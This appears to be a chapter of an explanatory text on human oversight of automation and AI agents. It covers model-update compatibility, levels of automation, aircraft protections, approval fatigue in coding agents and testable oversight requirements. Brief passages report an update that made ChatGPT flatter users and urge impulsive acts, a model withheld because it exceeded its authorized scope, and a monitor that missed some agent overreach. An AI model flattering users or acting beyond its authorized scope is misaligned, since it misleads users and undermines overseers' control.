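In the group's experiment with eight teams and eight scenarios, controllers did significantly better with GT-FIXIT on all six measures. This shows that they could use stored cases, but not that busy teams would keep adding accurate ones. Somebody also has to remove or correct old cases. A case that recommends switching to a backup unit becomes bad advice once that unit has failed. Mitchell suggested that unattended automation could use the same cases to resolve faults. An outdated case would then be more dangerous,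 because no controller would judge whether it still applied.

### How a satellite team maintained its automation

The EO-1 team, which was independent of the Georgia Tech group, had three members in 2008. Six operators had once worked solely on conducting passes by hand. Automation had also cut each calculation of the satellite's orbit from three hours to 30 minutes, saving about seven and a half hours over the three calculations the team did each week.

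DeHart and Sahin warn that teams that see automation only as a way to save labor may neglect the work of maintaining it. They recommend keeping the approved version of each program in one place, recording every change, and running a set of test cases on each update. A change to one line of code can affect the whole mission, and an operator who starts the program cannot see the change.

Before relying on a new automated procedure, the team ran it alongside the manual one and compared the results. The tests had to cover rare operations too, such as planning an engine burn to correct the orbit, even though the resulting commands would never be sent to the satellite. DeHart and Sahin also recommend repeating the manual process occasionally after the automation is in use. This can reveal wrong output, and it keeps people able to do the work if the automation fails. They had seen a danger that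 operators would trust an established process and stop looking for problems in its output.

More than one person must be able to repair the programs, or the team may lose that ability when one employee leaves. DeHart and Sahin therefore prefer a programming tool the team already knows to a more elegant one. Their advice comes from one team's experience, with no comparison to a team that worked differently, but it agrees with the Genie field study, which also led to calls for easier testing and standard software engineering.

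The EO-1 team extended its automation by writing programs that controlled several existing ones. This is easier if designers provide a way for later programs to start a procedure and collect its results. The team had a tool that could operate other programs by simulating keyboard and mouse input, but it worked only on Windows, and the main planning software ran on Linux or UNIX. The team could therefore add only what software written by others allowed.

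In *Enabling Air Force Satellite Ground System Automation Through Software Engineering*, Bentley found a larger version of this problem in the US Air Force's fragmented older ground systems. He recommends building new systems in layers so that, for example, replacing an antenna need not affect the software that plans a pass. He also recommends building simulators into the ground system so that teams can test changes without risking a satellite. Bentley based these recommendations on what worked in case studies of other organizations, but he did not measure how much each one helps.

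### Backward compatibility in learned models

Updating a learned model can change its behavior in ways the developer did not intend. Suppose a doctor has learned over a year that an AI system is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but whose remaining errors affect elderly patients. Despite the higher overall accuracy, the doctor may now accept wrong advice that the old version would not have given.

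Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, use this example to introduce a compatibility score. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Suppose the old model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 90, but the new one fails in 8 of the 80 that the old one got right. Both are right in 72 cases, so *C* is 72/80, or 0.90. Eight of the new model's ten errors are in cases where the operator had learned to trust the system.

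The cost depends on what the operator does. Suppose the operator knew exactly which 20 cases the old model got wrong and handled those by hand. In the table, as in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the operator earns 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for doing the work by hand.

| | Old model | New model, same habits | New model, after the operator has relearned its errors |
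|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Cases handled by hand needlessly | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $1.60 | $3.60 |

The more accurate model halves the operator's earnings until the operator learns where it fails.

A high score can also be misleading. A model with only ten errors can fail in at most ten of the 80 cases, so the lowest possible score in this example is 70/80, or 0.875, and the score of 0.90 is close to it. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the new model's errors are new, but under their formula it is 0 only if the new model fails in every case the old model got right. Developers should also report the share of the new model's errors that are new, which is 80% here.

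In the experiment, people hired online sorted boxes with help from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through the 150 boxes, the experimenters raised its accuracy to 85%. A compatible update might change a system that failed on blue squares into one that failed only on small blue squares. An incompatible update introduced errors on boxes the system had previously sorted correctly. People given a compatible update got better results, while those given the incompatible update did worse than people whose system had not improved.

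The experimenters assigned the correct answers at random, so participants could not tell from looking at a box that a recommendation was wrong. The effect may be smaller in real work, where a doctor, for example, might see from the patient's condition that the advice is bad.

Retraining does not reliably produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then new ones on 5,000, using data on repeat offending, credit risk and hospital deaths. The new classifiers all performed better overall, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old ones had got right. A routine update may change less, since few developers increase their training data 25-fold.

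Developers can train for compatibility by increasing the penalty for new errors. Training normally minimizes a loss *L*, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Bansal and colleagues add λ*D*, where *D* equals *L* for cases the old model got right and zero for the rest. An error on a case the old model got right then counts 1 + λ times as much. As developers raise λ, the new model generally becomes more compatible but eventually less accurate. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no drop in accuracy.

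### Updates to language models

A company that builds an agent on another company's language model usually cannot retrain the model this way, and may not even know when the provider has changed it. *You've Changed* (2025) describes how silent updates force developers to adapt their products, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with its successor.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured the problem with three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates left the models' behavior nearly unchanged or improved it, but behavior got worse in 22.9% of cases. The models were almost twice as likely to get much worse at meeting a requirement if the prompt did not state it. For example, one small GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it. The models also followed each stated requirement less reliably as the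 list grew, which limits how much developers can gain by writing down every requirement.

The problem persists in newer models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search. Newer versions failed in some cases that their predecessors had handled correctly, even when their overall scores improved. Major overhauls caused more disruption than minor updates. Compatibility also depends on the prompt, since one of the two prompts tested led to many more such failures than the other.

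Some failures are easy for a person to correct but might break a program that expects a certain format. For example, in a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript where the task required Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back to an earlier version on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

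The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings in training. A thumbs up shows that someone liked an answer, which is weak evidence that the answer was good for them. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. People had therefore used several different models under one name, and what they learned about one might not apply to the next.

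### Testing, delaying and reversing an update

The simplest protection is to keep using a fixed version of the model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends this where providers allow it, because application developers can then decide when to switch. This protection is temporary, since the provider may stop offering that version and the documents and tools around it continue to change, but it gives people time to test the replacement.

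A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests covering the system's main tasks and past failures. The tests run automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the method of finding documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. The tests check whether answers meet requirements, so two differently worded answers about a refund can both pass if each gives the right amount and neither promises money that the customer is not owed.

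The set should also include tasks that operators no longer check, because they are least likely to notice a new error there. An overall score can hide such errors, so the developer should compare the two versions case by case.

Randomness makes the results harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider had silently changed something. But the model may just have written a different answer. If a model normally passes a test 95% of the time, it will fail one run in 20 on average, even without an update. Four or more failures in 20 runs would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time, so they would be much better evidence of a change.

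If a problem appears after release, the developer can roll back to the earlier version, but this is not always safer. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that rolling back a successful upgrade can cause more failures than the upgrade did. In the example with 100 cases, the upgrade introduced 8 errors, but reversing it would bring back 18. Developers should also save the old prompt with the old model, since they may have rewritten it to suit the new one. Like other ways of undoing an agent's work, a rollback cannot reverse what people have already done on the system's advice.

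Operators also need to be told how an update changes their work. In the same example, announcing that accuracy had risen from 80% to 90% would encourage the operator to check less, even though eight trusted cases had become unreliable. If those cases share a feature, such as the type of form, the developer can tell operators to check cases of that type. If they have nothing in common, operators may have to check a sample of all cases for a while, or the developer may have to hold back the update.

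## When human command helps and when it does not

An operator with a clear display and a well-tested system can still make the result worse by overruling the system. Inspectability and the other principles are based on Billings's premise that a person should be in command, but they do not specify which decisions that person should make.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT researchers studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision.

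| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
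| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Suppose an AI agent handles refunds and its operator has gone to lunch. At level 5 the agent needs the operator's approval, so the customer waits until the operator returns. At level 6 the agent pays the refund if the operator doesn't veto it within a set time.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides work into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level of automation. Hospital software might diagnose a patient automatically, for example, while a doctor chooses the treatment.

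Some engineers and airlines have found levels of automation little help in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning recount in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that several airlines based their policies on a simple hierarchy of levels and later gave it up. Pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in many combinations, which have no natural order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The levels still describe precisely who has the final say over a single decision.

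### High automation with high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that putting automation and human control on a single scale makes designers think more of one must mean less of the other. He treats them as separate dimensions and argues that a good design can often have much of both. One of his examples is a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients.

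| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed dose | The machine chooses doses using sensors and the time of day |
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes prevents frequent doses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose and prevents an overdose |

The last design works because it divides the decisions between the patient and the software. Sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels, so the patient decides when to ask for relief. The software has information about the illness and earlier doses, so it determines how much is safe.

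But if the patient squeezes the trigger again after two minutes and the software blocks the request, more control for the machine means less for the patient in that decision. Shneiderman is right that designers need not choose between automation and human control for a whole device, but they do have to choose which one prevails in each disagreement. He also acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy, so for now a designer's claim to have achieved high levels of both is a matter of judgment.

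Shneiderman warns against too much human control as well as too much automation. Pilots, for instance, cannot engage a jet's reverse thrusters until a landing-gear sensor indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. He gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation and writes that its designers believed their system could not fail. But Boeing also counted on pilots to correct an unintended nose-down movement at once, so the accidents also show the danger of relying too much on human control.

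### Decisions too fast for a person

An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, while drivers need seconds to take over from an automated car. Shneiderman accepts that airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers leave no time for human intervention. His claim that a design can combine a high level of human control with a high level of automation therefore does not hold at the moment these devices act. People can control such devices only by designing, testing and later improving them, and he asks for extensive testing and for monitoring in use.

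He includes defensive weapons among these fast systems. Yet in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in defense is strong. These positions are compatible if an officer decides when and where to switch the weapon on, and so controls the conditions for firing but not each shot.

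Human control can also help after something has gone wrong if the damage can be undone, which is not the case with a missile strike. Shneiderman notes that trading algorithms have caused losses of billions of dollars in a few minutes, and that market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate records of the trades.

Aircraft manufacturers have had to decide whether the machine should be able to override the pilot. *Human-Automation Coordination Mediated by Reciprocal Sociality* (Sawaragi, 2002) distinguishes hard protection, where the machine can always override the person, from soft protection, where it only warns and advises. Airbus uses hard limits on its computer-controlled airliners. In normal operation, an A320's computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling up with more than 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g), however far the pilot moves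 the stick. Boeing's 777 does more than warn the pilot. Its control wheel pushes back beyond a bank of 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

A hard limit lets a pilot react faster. To avoid a mountain, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will keep the aircraft from stalling. On an aircraft without this protection, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull.

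The crew of the China Airlines 747 that dived toward the Pacific recovered with a pull of about 5 g, twice the 2.5 g that the A320's computers allow. The force damaged the aircraft, but everybody survived. With a 2.5 g limit, the crew would have needed more height to pull out. But a limit on bank angle might have stopped the aircraft from rolling so far, so the accident does not show which design is safer.

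Hard limits also depend on accurate sensors. In 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its computers sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight control computers responded by pushing the nose down, which injured more than 100 people. The captain immediately pulled back on his stick, but later said this seemed to have no effect at first.

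A designer who chooses a hard limit assumes that pilots would wrongly exceed it more often than the computers will wrongly enforce it. Comparing the two manufacturers' accident rates would not test this assumption well, because such events are rare and the aircraft differ in many other ways. Sawaragi suggests that pilots' preferences may depend on their training, their trust in their skills and the airports they use. He thinks they want to stay involved mainly to keep their minds active during the flight.

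### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The case for letting the machine act is especially strong when a fighter jet is about to hit the ground. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not responded, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

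The system's developers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. The system therefore acts only at the last moment, after a pilot who had seen the danger would already have pulled up. If it acted earlier, it would interrupt deliberate low flying, and pilots might switch it off. A conscious pilot can cancel the maneuver.

In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn and his F-16 dived. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive while his instructor was calling to him over the radio. An approval request would have been useless because the pilot was unconscious. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

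Billings was willing to accept this kind of independent action in 1991. It works because pilots almost never want to hit the ground, so the machine does not have to infer their intent, and because an unnecessary maneuver usually does little harm. An AI agent that makes an urgent payment has neither advantage, because its user may not want to pay and may be unable to get the money back.

### What happens when the automation fails

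Most decisions leave enough time for a person to take part, and experiments can show whether taking part helps. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more of the work at one stage or took over a later stage, such as choosing the action.

More automation improved routine work but made people perform worse when the automation failed and they had to continue by hand. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this "lumberjack effect" is named after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

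Onnasch and colleagues measured these trends with Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation and −1 if performance gets worse with every increase. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 after a failure. In the studies where the machine went from analyzing information to choosing an action, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90. Operators who may have to take over should therefore probably keep some part in choosing what to do. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, and tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large.

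*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar pattern from a weapons task. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than they did under full automation.

The best degree of automation depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose that when an operator chooses each action with the machine's advice, 97% of routine cases and 80% of failures end well. When the machine chooses, 99% of routine cases end well but only 40% of failures do. If all bad outcomes are equally harmful, letting the machine choose is better as long as it fails in fewer than about 1 case in 21. If mishandling a failure is 50 times as harmful as mishandling a routine case, letting the machine choose is better only if it fails in fewer than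 about 1 case in 1,000.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the 2014 result applies to real control rooms. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of the four, air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation on any measure. In another, airline pilots did better at routine work with more automation, but the analysis has no result for how they performed after a failure.

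Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and their performance after a failure did not get measurably worse. Their workload did not fall, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it would.

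Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this study had never failed. It guided crews through operating procedures and went on working when a valve in the plant failed to close. A crew with a broken valve and a working guide is in a very different position from a crew whose guide gives wrong instructions. They also made four other objections:

- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.
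- Only eight crews took part in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference.
- The test of awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- The crews themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

Wickens and Onnasch were defending their own meta-analysis, but the objection about the valve is sound. The nuclear study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when automation fails. Evidence from real control rooms is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their skeptical conclusion.

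The evidence on expert operators is mixed. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested expert operators in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings. Accidents such as the ATR-72 crash show that trained professionals can be unprepared when automation hands over control, but not how often this happens or whether less automation would have caused other accidents.

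### When a person improves on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. In theory, a person who checks an AI system's decisions should do at least as well as the system alone, by accepting everything except its mistakes.

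Combining people with an AI tended to produce better results than either achieved alone when the people outperformed the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Combinations also did worse on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, than on creating things, such as writing a text.

A careful reviewer can make an AI system's results worse. Suppose the system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer corrects 60 of its 100 mistakes but also overturns 90 of its 900 correct answers. The number of correct answers falls to 870.

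The reviewer may still be worth having if the 60 mistakes were much more serious than the 90 new ones, a difference that average accuracy does not capture. The experiments also used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. As systems improve, the AI will be better alone on more tasks, though people may also get better at judging when to overrule it.

People can learn to work well with machines. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) describes a 2005 online chess tournament in which two amateurs using computers beat both a supercomputer and teams of grandmasters. The amateurs knew less about chess than the grandmasters but were better at working with their computers. One tournament is weak evidence, but it fits the finding that how much a person helps depends on what they can add to a particular machine.

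### Approval requests and attention

Coding agents often ask their users to approve a command before they run it, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The user has full authority to refuse. But if an agent makes 120 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to understand, the user spends an hour a day reading them. If 1 request in 2,000 is harmful, the user will see one about every 17 working days. Few people can stay vigilant for such a rare event, as Bainbridge warned.

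Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of such requests. The company introduced an alternative partly out of concern that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentage alone does not show that users were inattentive, since a user who read every request carefully would also approve 93% if only 7% were bad. Researchers would have to measure how long users spent on each request or how many harmful ones they approved.

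Another Anthropic analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. This is plausible and resembles the supervisory control that pilots exercise. But people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent before they reached 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been different from the start. More frequent interruptions also do not show that users caught the actions that mattered, especially if the agent had already finished them.

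Designers can protect users' attention by having the system ask for approval less often. In 2025 Anthropic reported that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which limits the files and websites the agent can reach, cut approval requests by 84% in its internal use. The agent can act without asking within those limits, so the remaining requests are more likely to deserve careful reading.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative in which a second model screens the agent's actions in place of the user. The screening missed 17% of cases in a small test on real incidents where an agent had exceeded what its user wanted. That may be better than a tired user who approves everything, but it is worse than one who reads carefully. The screening suits people who would otherwise turn off approval requests, but it is a poor replacement for human review of a high-stakes change.

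A user who agrees to a task in advance and then stops watching also depends on the agent to stay within that task. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

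### Responsibility without the means to oversee

Laws and policies increasingly require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they can make matters worse. Research suggests that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they accept wrong advice from algorithms and overrule good advice. Yet the promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use.

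When an algorithm's decision harms somebody, the blame can fall on the official who approved it. The agency that bought the algorithm and the company that built it can point out that the official was free to reject the decision.

A benefits officer who has to review 200 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each and may not see the evidence behind them. The officer has the authority to overrule the system, but not the information or practical means that command also requires. Under such a policy, the officer is responsible for the outcome without the power over it that Billings thought responsibility required.

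Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public should be able to review both the justification and the evidence before the agency goes ahead. This process would be slow and expensive for minor uses, and an agency could still choose evidence that suited it. But it puts the burden of proof on the organization that chooses the system and sets the officer's workload.

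Removing the person does not reliably solve the problem either. Jones examined five legal approaches to automation and found that just adding or removing a person tended to undermine the value the law was meant to protect. Without the benefits officer, a claimant might have nobody to explain unusual circumstances to. The agency could instead let the system approve straightforward claims and have the officer examine the refusals. If 20 of the 200 decisions were refusals, the officer would have 24 minutes for each, but the agency would be accountable for approvals that nobody had checked.

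## Turning the principles into requirements and tests

An agency that must show that people can oversee its algorithm needs to know what would count as evidence. The requirement "The system shall be predictable" doesn't help, because no test result could prove that a system had violated it.

The FAA faces the same problem when manufacturers describe new cockpit equipment. Under its guidance document *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), a manufacturer has to describe which judgments, decisions and actions it expects from the pilots, and what other information it assumes they will use. Stating that a display is meant to "enhance situation awareness" is not enough, because many displays do this in different ways and an inspector would have nothing to check.

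The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written mainly at MITRE, shows how to make a general requirement specific. One example starts with the requirement that operators can redirect what the automation is doing. For a telescope that runs itself, this becomes two requirements: the operator can change the scan pattern, and the operator can intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome. To find out which tasks matter, the guide advises interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role.

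A tester can now check whether an operator can keep the dome open. But the requirement still needs a time limit, a type of operator and an acceptable failure rate. Without these, one success by the engineer who built the telescope would be enough to pass. The table gives a testable form of each principle, but the thresholds depend on the work.

| Principle | Requirement | Measure | Test procedure | Sign of failure |
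|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | Operators can tell from the display whether an action was right and why the system took it | Share of faults whose cause they identify, and share of correct actions they accept | Replay cases with planted faults among correct ones, pause, and ask | Operators can describe what happened but name the wrong cause |
| Predictability | Operators can anticipate the actions that matter | Share of correct predictions, compared with always guessing the commonest action | Pause before the system acts and ask what it will do next | Operators do no better than the guess, or miss the costly actions |
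| Repairability | Operators can stop the system, reverse its actions and remove the cause in the time available | Time to stop, share of the harm reversed, and whether the fault returns | Run an unannounced drill in a copy of the system | Part of the system keeps running, or the fault comes back |
| Learnability: the system learns from overrides | A confirmed override changes how the system handles similar cases and leaves others alone | Share of similar cases corrected, and share of other cases changed | Override one action, then present variants and look-alikes | The system repeats the error or applies the lesson too widely |
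| Learnability: people learn the system | New operators perform well enough after the planned training | Their scores on the inspectability, predictability and repairability tests | Test them after training, and again after weeks with little practice | Only veterans or designers pass |
| Maintainability | Someone who did not build the system can change it without breaking what works | Time to make the change, and the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right | Make a realistic change and run past cases on both versions | Only the original author can make the change, or trusted cases go wrong |

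These measures record what operators can do. Asking operators how well they understand the system is easier but less reliable. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) cites studies in which air traffic controllers either controlled traffic or only monitored it. Those who only monitored were less aware of the situation, but might rate their awareness just as high. If the only test had been a questionnaire, the monitoring role could therefore have passed despite reducing controllers' awareness.

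### Testing a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message and looks up the order and the shop's policy. It then pays, refuses, asks the customer for more information, or passes the request to the operator on duty.

To test predictability, a tester selects 40 past requests that the operators have not seen and pauses the agent once in each, just before it acts. The operator sees the usual screen and predicts which of the four actions the agent will take next. Controllers in the AutoPass evaluation also answered questions while a replay was paused, but they had to explain events that had already happened.

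The operators are right 34 times, or 85% of the time. The 95% interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 71% to 93%, which is roughly the range of true success rates compatible with this result. The agent has passed if the shop required 70%, but the test is inconclusive if it required 80%. The shop would need about 250 points with the same 85% success rate to raise the lower limit to 80%.

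Even the pass at 70% depends on how the tester chose the cases. If the agent paid in 32 of the 40 cases, an operator who always answered "pay" would score 80% without understanding anything. Choosing ten cases of each action would reduce that score to 25%, but the result would no longer estimate how often operators are right in an ordinary day's work, when most requests may be easy.

The interval also depends on the 40 answers being independent. If four operators gave ten answers each, one confused operator could account for most of the errors. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 40 answers carry about as much information as 21 independent ones (40 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 21). The interval then widens to about 65% to 95%, and the agent no longer clearly passes at 70%.

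The six wrong answers deserve a closer look than the average score. It does little harm if an operator expects a payment and the agent asks a question instead, but if the operator expects a question and the agent pays $900, the shop could lose $900. Suppose ten of the 40 points involved payments above $200 and the operators predicted all ten correctly. The tester could then be 95% confident only that the true error rate for such payments is below about 26%. To be equally confident that it is below 5%, the tester would need 59 correct predictions in a row.

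If the score is good, the shop could rely on these operators to predict what this version of the agent will do with requests like those in the test. The score would not show that the agent's decisions are right, because an operator may correctly predict a wrong refusal. It also would not show that an operator with 200 requests waiting would look at the screen in time to intervene.

The other principles need their own tests of the same agent:

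- **Inspectability.** The tester replays 40 finished cases. In 20 of them the agent has made a planted mistake, such as reading the date of a different order. Operators must find the cause of at least 16 mistakes and wrongly reject no more than two of the 20 correct decisions. The second condition catches operators who call everything a mistake. Repeating the agent's own explanation does not count unless the operator can point to the record that supports it.
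- **Repairability.** In a copy of the system, the agent starts paying every refund twice. The bank sends transfers after an hour's hold. In at least nine of ten drills, the operator must notice, stop the agent and cancel the duplicates before the hold ends. A driver's takeover time starts at a warning or a hazard, but here the clock starts with the first duplicate, since noticing it may take most of the hour. Somebody then corrects the cause, and the tester runs the same requests again.
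- **Learning from overrides.** The agent refuses a refund because 30 days have passed. The operator overrides it, since the limit does not apply to goods that arrived damaged. The tester then presents 20 late requests about damaged goods and 20 about undamaged ones, some of which mention damage to another item. The agent must pay at least 18 of the first group and no more than one of the second. An agent that had learned to pay every late request would fail.
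- **Learning by people.** Eight new operators take the predictability test and the drill after one day of training, and at least seven must pass both. They repeat the tests after a month in which the agent has needed few corrections.
- **Maintainability.** The shop cuts the return period for electronics to 14 days. An employee who did not write the agent's instructions has one working day to make the change. The tester then runs 500 past cases that the new policy should not affect. If the old version got 460 right, a required compatibility score of 99% allows at most four new errors among them. None of the four may be a wrong payment above $200.

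If the new operators fail, the shop should first look for anything on the screen that misled several of them in the same way, before giving them another day of training. The FAA used to accept cockpit features known to contribute to errors if training or procedures were supposed to make up for them, but now considers this often inappropriate.

The shop also should not average the results, because perfect predictability does not help an operator who sees a double payment coming and cannot stop it. A small test is still useful. If payments continue after the operator presses "Stop" in even one drill, the shop has found a fault it can repair.

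### What the rules and standards require

Cockpit equipment in large American airliners must meet rule 25.1302, which covers several of the principles. The current text, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires behavior that is "predictable and unambiguous" and lets the crew intervene in a manner suited to the task. The crew must also be able, as far as practicable, to manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

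The FAA interprets predictability broadly enough to include inspectability. A qualified crew must be able to know what the system is doing and why, and what it will do in foreseeable circumstances, but does not need to know how its program works. The rule sets no pass mark, so the manufacturer proposes how to demonstrate compliance. The FAA expects stronger evidence for equipment that is new, complex or closely connected with other systems. Analysis alone cannot show that a new type of control works in turbulence or poor light, so the manufacturer has to test it.

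The European rule, quoted in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, has almost the same wording. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, the American rule removed differences from Europe's "without affecting current industry design practices". The American rule therefore probably did more to make established practice compulsory than to raise the standard.

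The FAA has a separate standard for the systems it buys itself, such as those for air traffic control. The current edition is Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), which warns that applying it takes expert judgment. Billings clearly influenced the automation chapter of the 2003 edition, the FAA's *Automation*, which cites him for the requirements that automation keep the user in command and behave predictably.

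In such a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the 2003 standard, systems "shall" behave predictably and keep the user in command. They "should" be simple to learn, and they "should" let the user override them unless there is too little time for the user to decide. Designers "shall" test automation with representative users in realistic conditions, including conditions where the automation fails.

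Cardosi and colleagues drafted a replacement for the automation chapter. Their draft changes giving users an active role from a "shall" in 2003 to a "should". They also moved material on maintenance, training and operational testing out of the chapter for use in other documents. This may suit FAA specialists, but designers who read only the automation chapter could miss guidance on keeping a system correct after delivery.

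Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compare a plant's interfaces with the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, last revised in 2020). They also use the NRC's *NUREG-0711, Rev. 3* to review twelve elements of the applicant's human factors program, including task analysis, staffing and training. A refund agent whose interface passed every test could still fail this kind of review, for instance if the shop had one operator for work that needed three.

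IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, such as users and accident investigators. A buyer can specify a level and check whether the product reaches it. At one level, a user can ask why the system has just done something. At a higher level, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation, which helps with predictability. This answer is useful only if the system then behaves as described, so a tester should put the system in that situation and compare its behavior with the answer.

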